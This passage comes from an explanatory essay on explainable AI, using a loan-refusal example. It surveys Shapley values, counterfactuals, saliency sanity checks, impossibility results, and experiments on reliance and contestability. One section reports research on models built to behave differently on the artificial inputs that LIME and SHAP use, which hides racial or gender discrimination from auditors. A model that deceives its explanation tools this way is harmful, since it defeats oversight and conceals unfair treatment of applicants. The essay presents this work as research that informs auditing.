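| Neither problem | 35 points | 15 | 20 |
| Missed payment only | 25 points | 25 | 0 |
| High debt only | 30 points | 0 | 30 |
| Average past applicant | 30 points | 13 | 17 |

Every row is correct. As with the applicant's brother and colleague, who both got loans, the true explanation depends on the comparison.

The result also depends on how we fill in the features that haven't been switched yet. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses values typical of people who share the features already switched, although software often treats features as unrelated to reduce computation. Under the original definition, a feature that the model never uses can get a share. If people with high debt miss more payments, then learning that someone has high debt raises the risk we expect the model to predict for them, even if the model uses only missed payments.

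### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people statements such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." To find one, software searches for an altered case x′ that minimises

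λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the person wants and d is the distance from the original case x. The software raises λ until the altered case gets close enough to y′.

The loan model has two counterfactuals that each change one fact. Without the high debt, the applicant's risk would be 15%, and without the missed payment it would be 10%. Either change alone would get her approved, so giving her only one as "the" reason for the refusal would be misleading. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several counterfactuals.

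When features are numbers, the nearest counterfactual depends on how we measure distance. Under the lender's earlier points formula, the applicant was eight points short, so she needed either 8,000 more in income or debt eight percentage points lower. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. If incomes typically differ from the median by 10,000 and debts by five percentage points, the income change has a distance of 0.8 and the debt change 1.6, so the income change is nearer. If debts instead typically differ by 20 percentage points, the debt change has a distance of 0.4 and is nearer.

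The search can also suggest impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. Until they scaled the features in their distance measure, one student needed an earlier grade average of −1.6 and another needed 8.4.

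The counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on it. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

A counterfactual also holds every other feature fixed, but a real change in one feature may change others. As with the written debt rule, a pay rise would lower the applicant's debt as a percentage of her income, so under the points formula she would qualify at about 35,800 instead of 40,000.

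### Heat maps that survive scrambling

The features of an image are its pixels, and the usual explanation is a heat map of how much each pixel matters. The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change with a slight change in each pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network. GradCAM works from a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map.

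In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains the network's decisions should change drastically as this happens. The gradient and GradCAM maps did, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and from a method that combines it with GradCAM stayed the same.

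Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for labelling a picture "bird", so people may accept it even if it has nothing to do with the network.

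After a little scrambling, the Integrated Gradients map no longer matched the original at all in which pixels counted for or against the label. But the bird's shape remained visible, so a person looking at the map could easily have missed the change.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. On images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. So a method that fails the original test may still be useful for some tasks. Researchers still use the test on new methods, including in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But passing it shows only that a map depends on the network in some way. The map could still misrepresent how the network reached its output.

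### Disagreement between methods

Practitioners often find that these methods conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost all routinely used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They expected the methods to give the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect, though not the same numbers. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree about whether a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal or against it.

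Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement between explanations in several ways. The simplest measure is the share of top k features that two explanations have in common. They compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

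Two explanations can disagree even when both are faithful. In the table of Shapley values, the top feature is the missed payment in one row and debt in the next, so their top-one agreement is zero, yet both rows are correct. Mattioli and colleagues argue that popular methods rest on different assumptions about what an explanation is. With plain gradients, for instance, an explanation depends only on the model and the input, while with Integrated Gradients it also depends on a reference point. The data scientists had difficulty because they had no stated question against which to judge the explanations.

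### Models that mislead the methods

A lender may also want to hide how its model makes decisions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided real people's cases entirely by race or, on German credit data, by gender. They showed that such models can be designed so that standard LIME and SHAP software produces explanations with no sign that race or gender mattered. This is possible because both methods test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones, and a model can behave differently on them.

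An innocent-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence when the company supplying the model has a reason to mislead. In any case, Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias. An auditor who compared the model's actual decisions across groups would find this kind of discrimination immediately.

### Limits that better software cannot remove

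Even exact explanations from an honest lender can leave out what the applicant needs to know. Suppose a second lender has a different model but the same 20% limit:

| | First lender's risk | Second lender's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5% | 5% |
| High debt only | 10% | 25% |
| Missed payment only | 15% | 30% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |

When the applicant is compared with someone who has neither problem, her Shapley values are the same for both lenders, at 15 points for debt and 20 for the missed payment. But the first lender would approve her if she fixed either problem, while the second would still refuse her. She can't tell from the Shapley values whether fixing one problem would be enough.

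*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about methods whose shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and which treat each feature separately when the model adds up separate effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both such methods. For any share these methods might give a feature, and any way the output might respond to small changes in that feature, there is a model that has both. So someone who uses the shares alone to judge how the model responds can't guarantee a rate of correct detections higher than their rate of false alarms, which is no better than they could guarantee by guessing.

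Suppose a model uses only income, and an applicant's risk equals the average risk in the comparison group. The Shapley value for income is then zero, even though her risk might fall steeply if she earned slightly more. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that mistakenly took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take a range of values and that the model could have almost any shape, as a neural network could, so it doesn't apply to linear models. It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the methods mislead people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used explanations to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and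 Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the problem to other kinds of explanation in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They consider all the models that a lender might be using and that would give the applicant the output she got. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases. They prove that Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and that gradients are uninformative if it could be any smooth function. Collecting explanations for any finite number of people doesn't change this.

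Most counterfactuals have the same weakness. An applicant may learn that an income of 40,000 would have brought approval, but a sufficiently erratic model could still refuse her at 41,000. If the software guaranteed that raising her income to 40,000 was the smallest change that worked, she would also know that every smaller change fails. Günther and colleagues note that practical software doesn't guarantee this.

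The explanations become informative once people know that the model is simple enough, such as a tree of limited depth. This supports Günther and colleagues' suspicion that after-the-fact explanations work reliably only for models that are already fairly simple. However, their results concern what people can conclude with certainty. Real models are rarely as erratic as the ones in the proofs, and someone who only needs a good guess may learn more than the theorems imply.

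*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. If high debt and missed payments mostly occur in the same people, two equally accurate models may rely on them to different degrees. A faithful ranking would then differ between the models, so it would not be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

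An unstable ranking may be acceptable for a refused applicant, because the decision about her came from one particular model. The instability matters more if the lender treats the ranking as a finding about why people default.

### Finding errors during development

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want researchers to stop using explanations added after training to explain black boxes to users. Like Rudin, they argue that a second, simpler model can't be completely faithful to a black box. This objection is stronger against LIME than against counterfactuals, because anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed application.

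Afroogh and colleagues accept that these tools are useful for debugging, as do Günther and colleagues. A developer can treat an explanation as a clue and then test it, so an occasional misleading one does little harm.

Explanations added after training can help people spot a fault in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's highlighted images, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small and the fault was unusually simple, but a developer could confirm it by testing the classifier on photos of huskies in snow.

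Ribeiro and colleagues' other example, a classifier that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, had a more realistic fault. It was 94% accurate on test posts from the same collection, but only 57.3% accurate on websites about the two subjects. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and happened to appear mostly in the atheism posts. Training the classifier without many of these misleading words lowered its accuracy on the original test to 88.6% but raised its accuracy on the websites to 69.0%. People with no training in machine learning could also improve the classifier by reading LIME's explanations and choosing words to remove.

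These successes are consistent with the impossibility results, because the developers had a specific suspicion to look for, knew enough about the subject to recognise it, and could check it on new data. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend that people state exactly what they want to know and then test the model directly. The number of runs this takes depends on the question. In their example, checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect at least 90% of the models that do, even if the model's output can't change too abruptly. One run is enough to find out whether the lender's model would have approved the applicant without her missed payment.

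## Do explanations help people follow the right recommendations?

A developer can treat an explanation as a clue to test later, but a loan officer has to decide on the application in front of him. Researchers have run many experiments that put people in a similar position. But 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online workers rather than experts, so the results may not carry over to officers who handle loans every day.

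### Explanations and stated trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They call this "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results section. "Weak" seems more accurate, because a correlation of 0.20 means that explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Chance explains only about a fifth of the variation among the studies' results, so the link was probably much stronger in some settings than in others.

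Even a strong correlation would not show that people were right to trust these systems. Suppose two lenders add the same kind of explanation to their systems, and the officers at both then rate their trust one point higher. One system is right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Both results would count as evidence that explanations increase trust, but the officers at the second lender would now have more trust in a system that does no better than a coin flip.

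People's trust may also depend little on an explanation's content. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculations made little difference to the residents. They trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers had made it, not a company seeking profit.

The results for clinicians are mixed too. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten studies. In five, explanations increased clinicians' trust in AI. In three, they had no clear effect, and in the other two, the effect depended on the kind of explanation.

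### Explained advice and plain advice

Researchers have to compare people's answers with the right ones to find out whether explanations improve decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments that did this. People who received recommendations with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who had no help, but only 0.09 higher than people who received recommendations without explanations.

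Suppose loan officers each judge 100 applications, and the number they get right has a standard deviation of ten. An average officer would get about five more right with explained recommendations than when working alone, but only about one more than with recommendations without explanations, so most of the benefit comes from the recommendation itself.

Even that one extra answer is doubtful. Haag rated how likely each experiment was to give a biased result, for example because the researchers had removed some participants afterwards. Explanations improved scores by 0.28 standard deviations in the experiments with a high risk of bias, but by only 0.05 in those with a low risk, and that smaller improvement could easily be chance.

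The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Explanations that show how much each feature mattered, such as those from LIME and SHAP, improved scores by 0.11 standard deviations, and similar past cases improved them by 0.07. Counterfactuals lowered them by 0.02. These differences could be due to chance, so a lender has no good reason to expect better decisions from switching kinds alone.

Explanations may not help specialists much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI system's prediction. Adding a heat map brought this to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

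An average effect near zero could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations help in some cases and do harm in others.

### Right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a flaw in earlier experiments that seemed to favour explanations: the AI systems were much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI system that gave explanations. The system alone was right 87% of the time, so the best policy would have been to use its answers without human involvement.

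When an AI system is that much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores. This happened to the officer in the earlier example of 100 loan cases, who began to follow the AI every time. If he and the AI had been equally accurate, each would have been right in half of their disagreements, so following the AI every time would not have improved his score on average.

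Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In their experiments, 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlights on the most influential words in a review or an argument for an answer to a logic question.

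People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. But explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Rosenbacke describes a similar result from 41 medical practitioners deciding on chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

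Some experiments can't show whether explanations help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports improved accuracy, but all the advice in the study was correct, so explanations that simply made people agree with everything would have produced an equally good result.

### Readable models and missed mistakes

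In most of these experiments, the explanations came from a separate method or from a human expert. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better when the model itself is readable. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with help from a model.

The model was a simple weighted sum of either two features or all eight. Some people saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded price, so everyone received identical advice and any difference in people's answers had to come from how the model looked.

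The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, people with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual one, and then estimated the price themselves. Ten were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model understood it best, as measured by how well they guessed its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though following it would have improved their estimates. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at correcting its mistakes on the two unusual apartments than people who could not.

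This result counts against the idea that people who can predict what a model will do will also notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. In their last experiment, they showed some people a note saying that these apartments were unusual, and for those people the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

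The experiment doesn't contradict Rudin's experience with New York's electrical grid, where reading the models exposed errors in the data. Rudin's team had time to study its models, whereas the participants in this experiment were lay people who had only just seen theirs. A loan officer with a queue of applications may be more like the participants than like Rudin's team.

### Why explained mistakes are convincing

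People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw SHAP explanations with the AI system's recommendations. The system was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right about only half the cars.

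People who found the system more transparent also rated it as more competent and held it more responsible for the result. People who rated it higher on competence or responsibility were more likely to abandon a right answer for the system's wrong one. Among people who rated the system equally competent and equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made this mistake less often. But this benefit was smaller than the harm linked to higher ratings of competence and responsibility.

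These findings are suggestive, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations but not how people rated the system. People gave their ratings after finishing the task, and some may have called the system competent because they had already followed it. Seeing explanations was only weakly correlated with following wrong advice (0.105), and a correlation that small could be due to chance in a group of 200.

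An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to find. People answered first alone, then after seeing an AI system's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or text written by a language model.

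| | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. Every participant saw an explanation when they looked at the puzzle for the third time, so some of the extra confidence may have come from the third look itself. A loan officer who became more confident without becoming more accurate would be less likely to ask a colleague to check the decision.

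Another reason is that checking an explanation takes effort. In interviews described by Rosenbacke, some doctors and pharmacists skipped explanations because they seemed too long, too complex or irrelevant, or because reading them delayed a decision. Others looked at explanations only to confirm what they already thought.

Skipping an explanation may be reasonable. Raees and Papangelis, drawing on work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, describe people as weighing the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them. Someone will check an AI system's advice more carefully before sending an email to their boss than when judging the mood of a tweet. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch, as a highlighted path does for a maze. A list of Shapley values doesn't do this for a loan, because the officer still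 has to read the whole file to decide whether the model is right about the applicant.

What people already believe also affects how they use advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports on a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. For some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams usually used this advice well. But when one AI system repeated a team's wrong answer and the right answer was also available, the team failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this, apparently because they were too sure of their first answer.

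The players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question. Coherent reasoning that showed an understanding of the question was a better sign that the answer was right.

### How researchers measure reliance

Experiments on reliance are hard to compare because they measure it differently. One simple measure is how often people's final answers agree with the AI's. Suppose the officer in the example of 100 cases never looks at the AI's recommendations. He will still agree with the AI in 62 cases, because both are right in 56 and both are wrong in six. A researcher who measured agreement could conclude that he relied on the AI most of the time.

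Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a slightly better method, which checks whether people's final answers are right both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. But this method also gives the officer undeserved credit, because he would appear to have followed 56 of the AI's 80 right recommendations and rejected 14 of its 20 wrong ones.

Another ten experiments had people give a first answer before seeing the advice, then used the two measures described earlier, how often people switch to the AI's right answers and how often they keep their own. The officer would score 0 out of 24 on the first and 14 out of 14 on the second, which makes it clear that he ignored the AI.

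When the answer is a number, such as a price, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice. If someone values an apartment at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000, they have moved halfway, and the "weight of advice" is 0.5. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this measure in their third experiment and found no meaningful difference between people who saw the clear two-feature model and people who saw the eight-feature black box.

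Asking people for a first answer can change how they behave. In that third experiment, people who saw the model's weights were better at correcting its mistakes than similar people had been in the first two. Perhaps they noticed the extra bathrooms while making their own estimates. Most experiments on appropriate reliance now require a first answer, so they may underestimate how often people accept wrong advice in workplaces where the recommendation is already on the screen when someone opens the file.

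Trust ratings are an even less reliable guide. In the car experiment, trust in the AI's competence correlated more strongly with switching to its wrong answers (0.26) than with switching to its right ones (0.17).

People may not distinguish between the things researchers ask them to rate. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults 15 predictions from an AI system that looks for skin cancer. People rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. Correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so most people seem to have treated them as the same question.

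### Ways to reduce overreliance

If people read explanations too passively, one remedy is to make them think before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which includes making people commit to their own answer first. Ventura and colleagues cite this work as evidence that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance and can improve joint performance even when explanations are available. Raees and Papangelis list it among the few methods with a positive effect, along with giving people a second opinion. A bank could adopt it simply by hiding the recommendation until the officer has entered a provisional decision, although every decision would then take longer.

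Another idea is to show people the case against the recommendation. Bansal and colleagues tried this in a pilot study with beer reviews, highlighting words that suggested a positive review in one colour and words that suggested a negative review in another. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations than when they saw only the words that supported the AI's answer, but they were less accurate overall. The researchers then showed both sides only when the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

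Designers can also replace the explanation with the probability that the AI gives to each option. In a second experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues tested five groups of 20 people on puzzles chosen so that the AI was right on six out of ten. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a written explanation found the right answer 16% of the time, compared with 38% for people who saw the probabilities. With such small groups, this difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was about the same whether people saw an explanation, the probabilities, or only the AI's answer.

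Probabilities can only help if they are accurate. In the trivia tournament, when the players and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for working out who was right.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how often the final answer would have been right if a rule, instead of the person, had chosen between the person's answer and the AI's. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI's top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities. They calculated this afterwards from the same people's answers, so the rule still needs to be tested on new puzzles. But the result suggests that the AI's probabilities contained useful information that people weren't using.

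Warnings about a system's weaknesses have had modest effects. Everyone in the skin cancer experiment saw a heat map and a score for how reliable each prediction was. Before starting, some groups also saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and one group got a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the prediction a lot. Only this warning affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance, and only on some measures. It made no clear difference to their trust in the system as a whole.

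The participants in that experiment never found out which predictions were correct, so it isn't surprising that they didn't get better at judging the system over the 15 cases. The trivia players could see when an AI system gave a wrong answer, and they could stop it from answering on its own for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing this than they would have by letting the AI answer throughout. On questions where the teams saw the AI's advice, their share of wrong answers also fell with practice, from 28% to 18%. Loan officers are in a worse position, since they may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learn whether someone they refused would have repaid.

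### When explanations helped

The best result for explanations comes from Cohen and colleagues' third experiment, which used LSAT questions. They divided 80 people into four groups and again chose questions so that the AI, this time ChatGPT-5, was right on six out of ten.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
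| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's own explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, as appropriate reliance requires. They were also the only group to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. The group had only 20 people, and they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes, but the improvement was large and statistically significant.

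A likely reason is that people can check an argument about logic against the question itself. If the AI picks the wrong option, its argument must contain a mistake, which a careful reader may find. A written description of a visual pattern may be harder to check, which would explain why the same kind of help did so little for the puzzles. This can't be the whole reason, though, because the experts' explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' earlier study, were also arguments about logic and helped much less. People rated the AI's explanations as clearer.

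The trivia tournament also suggests that explanations work better when people can check them. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. Players could look at those clues and see whether they fitted.

People also need to know enough to use an explanation, but not so much that it adds nothing. Rosenbacke describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 223 doctors read X-rays with advice. Doctors in internal and emergency medicine were more accurate when marks on the image showed the basis for the advice. The marks made no significant difference to radiologists, who could presumably find the same spots themselves. The benefit came from correct advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the marks would have helped doctors notice wrong advice.

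For the loan officer, the closest equivalent would be an explanation that identifies something he can look up in the file, rather than only the 20 points that the applicant's payment history added to her risk. If he knows that the model counted a missed payment in March, he can look up March and find that she was in hospital.

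## Does an explanation help an affected person challenge a decision?

A loan officer can overrule a recommendation, but an applicant must first decide whether to challenge the decision and then persuade someone else that it was wrong. An explanation may help her build a case, or it may convince her that she has no grounds for a challenge.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested how explanations affect people's willingness to appeal. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court, assisted by AI, had ruled against them. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports that explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point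 scale. On the same scale, their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

The explanations seem to have increased trust mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This finding is less secure than the others because the researchers could choose who got an explanation but not how respected each person felt. It is still plausible, because a court that explains itself treats the person as someone who deserves an answer. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, a study of the right to an explanation in court, distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest a ruling, which are that it corrects errors and that it respects their dignity.

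Explanations could make people feel respected but leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, and 100 of them are wrong. Without explanations, 60% of people appeal, whether or not their ruling is wrong. If every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds, the court corrects 60 mistakes. Now suppose explanations lower the appeal rate to 45% for everyone. The court then corrects 45 mistakes, but it hears 135 fewer appeals against correct rulings, so its managers may think the explanations are a success. A useful explanation would discourage appeals from the 900 people whose rulings were right and encourage them from the 100 whose rulings were wrong.

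The participants only imagined a ruling, and people with money or liberty at stake might behave differently. Either way, a lower average intention to appeal is no evidence that people can tell a wrong ruling from a right one, just as higher trust is no evidence that loan officers can spot an AI system's mistakes.

### Changing your circumstances or changing the decision

Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision next time. Contestability means being able to show that a decision was wrong and have it overturned. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out that the two start from opposite assumptions. A loan applicant who wants recourse accepts that the lender judged her correctly and asks what to change, while one who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid the loan.

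The applicant with high debt and a missed payment could seek recourse or challenge the decision. If she pays down her debt and applies again, the lender's model will put her risk of default at 15%, below the lender's 20% limit. Or she could argue that the missed payment belongs to someone else. If she is right, she should get the loan she originally asked for. A counterfactual explanation such as "without the high debt, we would have approved you" is good advice if she wants recourse, but it doesn't help her challenge the decision, and it suggests that she is the one who needs to change.

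Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse and contestability usually require different facts. People seeking recourse need to know about things they can change, such as debt, while people challenging a decision often need to know about things they can't change, such as race or age. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes. A lender may also have good reason to hide a mistake, though it has little reason to hide how people can qualify.

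### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is wrong in one sense if the applicant would have repaid. Nobody can observe this when she applies, so the lender sets a limit on the risk it will accept. A refusal is wrong in a second sense if her true risk of not repaying, given her features, is within that limit.

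We can write the second sense as a formula. Let p(x) be the true chance of repayment for people with features x, and let τ be the lender's cut-off, which is 80% in our example. The lender should approve anyone with

p(x) > τ

The lender doesn't know p, so it uses a model's estimate, p̂. It may not know x either, because its records may contain mistakes, so it uses the recorded features, x̃. In practice it therefore approves anyone with

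p̂(x̃) > τ

When the two tests give different answers, either the model or the data must be at fault.

A refusal can follow the lender's policy even if the applicant would have repaid. If 40% of people with the applicant's features default, the lender is following its policy when it refuses them all, although 60% of them would have repaid. People may also object to the policy itself, for example because its limit on default risk is too strict or the model uses race. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such objections aside.

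### Errors somewhere nearby

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would expose errors by clashing with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a clash when they trained a decision tree on 1,000 German loan records. The tree refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344. A counterfactual search showed that it would have approved the same person for 1,382, and LIME also indicated that asking for more raised the chance of approval, which is hard to justify.

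But it isn't clear that this person should have got the loan. If two nearly identical requests deserve the same decision, the tree got one of them wrong, and the mistake may have been the approval. The lender could admit the fault and correct it by refusing both requests.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Even when people's common sense is correct, a counterfactual that conflicts with it shows only that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near their case.

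One of their invented examples shows this. Each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone above 0.5. But the lender uses a badly wrong model, whose estimated chance of repayment rises to 100% at a score of 0.5, then falls to zero at a score of 1. As a result, the lender refuses an applicant with a score of 0.2 but would approve her at 0.26. Approving people at 0.26 is a real error, but the lender is still right to refuse her.

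When a LIME explanation conflicts with the truth, the conflict can show even less about whether the decision was wrong. Someone with a score of 0.6 could learn from LIME that a higher score would hurt her, when it would actually help. The model estimates her chance of repayment at 80% when it is really 60%, but both figures are above the cut-off, so the lender is right to approve her. It also decides correctly for everyone with a similar score. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a related result for Anchors, a method that looks for a simple rule under which the model's decision almost always stays the same in nearby cases.

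Common sense can also be wrong. Two applicants may differ only in age, one 17 and the other 18, but the law may allow only the older one to sign a loan agreement. Very high incomes sometimes go with irregular self-employment, so a higher income could be a legitimate reason for caution.

The German example shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. The researchers let the tree grow without limit, and it classified only 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in roughly 70%.

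Whether a model's error on a similar case helps an applicant depends on what she has to prove. Huang and Grote think contestability requires only enough evidence to start a review, not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the applicant who would have done better by asking for 38 more has a reasonable case for review, because a lender that learns its model rewards people for borrowing more should want a person to look at her file. Freiesleben and colleagues are less convinced, because most models make errors somewhere, so nearly everyone could demand a review on these grounds.

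### When a counterfactual is enough

A counterfactual is much stronger evidence if it shows that a decision depended on something the decision-maker isn't allowed to use. If an employer's system would have offered a candidate an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, Huang and Grote think he has grounds to demand that the employer revoke its decision. It doesn't matter that another year of experience, a smaller change, would also have got him the interview.

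Most cases are less clear. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. To challenge a rejection, he would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his illness had lowered his result and that it didn't affect his work. He had earlier job reports to support the last point, but another candidate given the same counterfactual explanation might not have such evidence.

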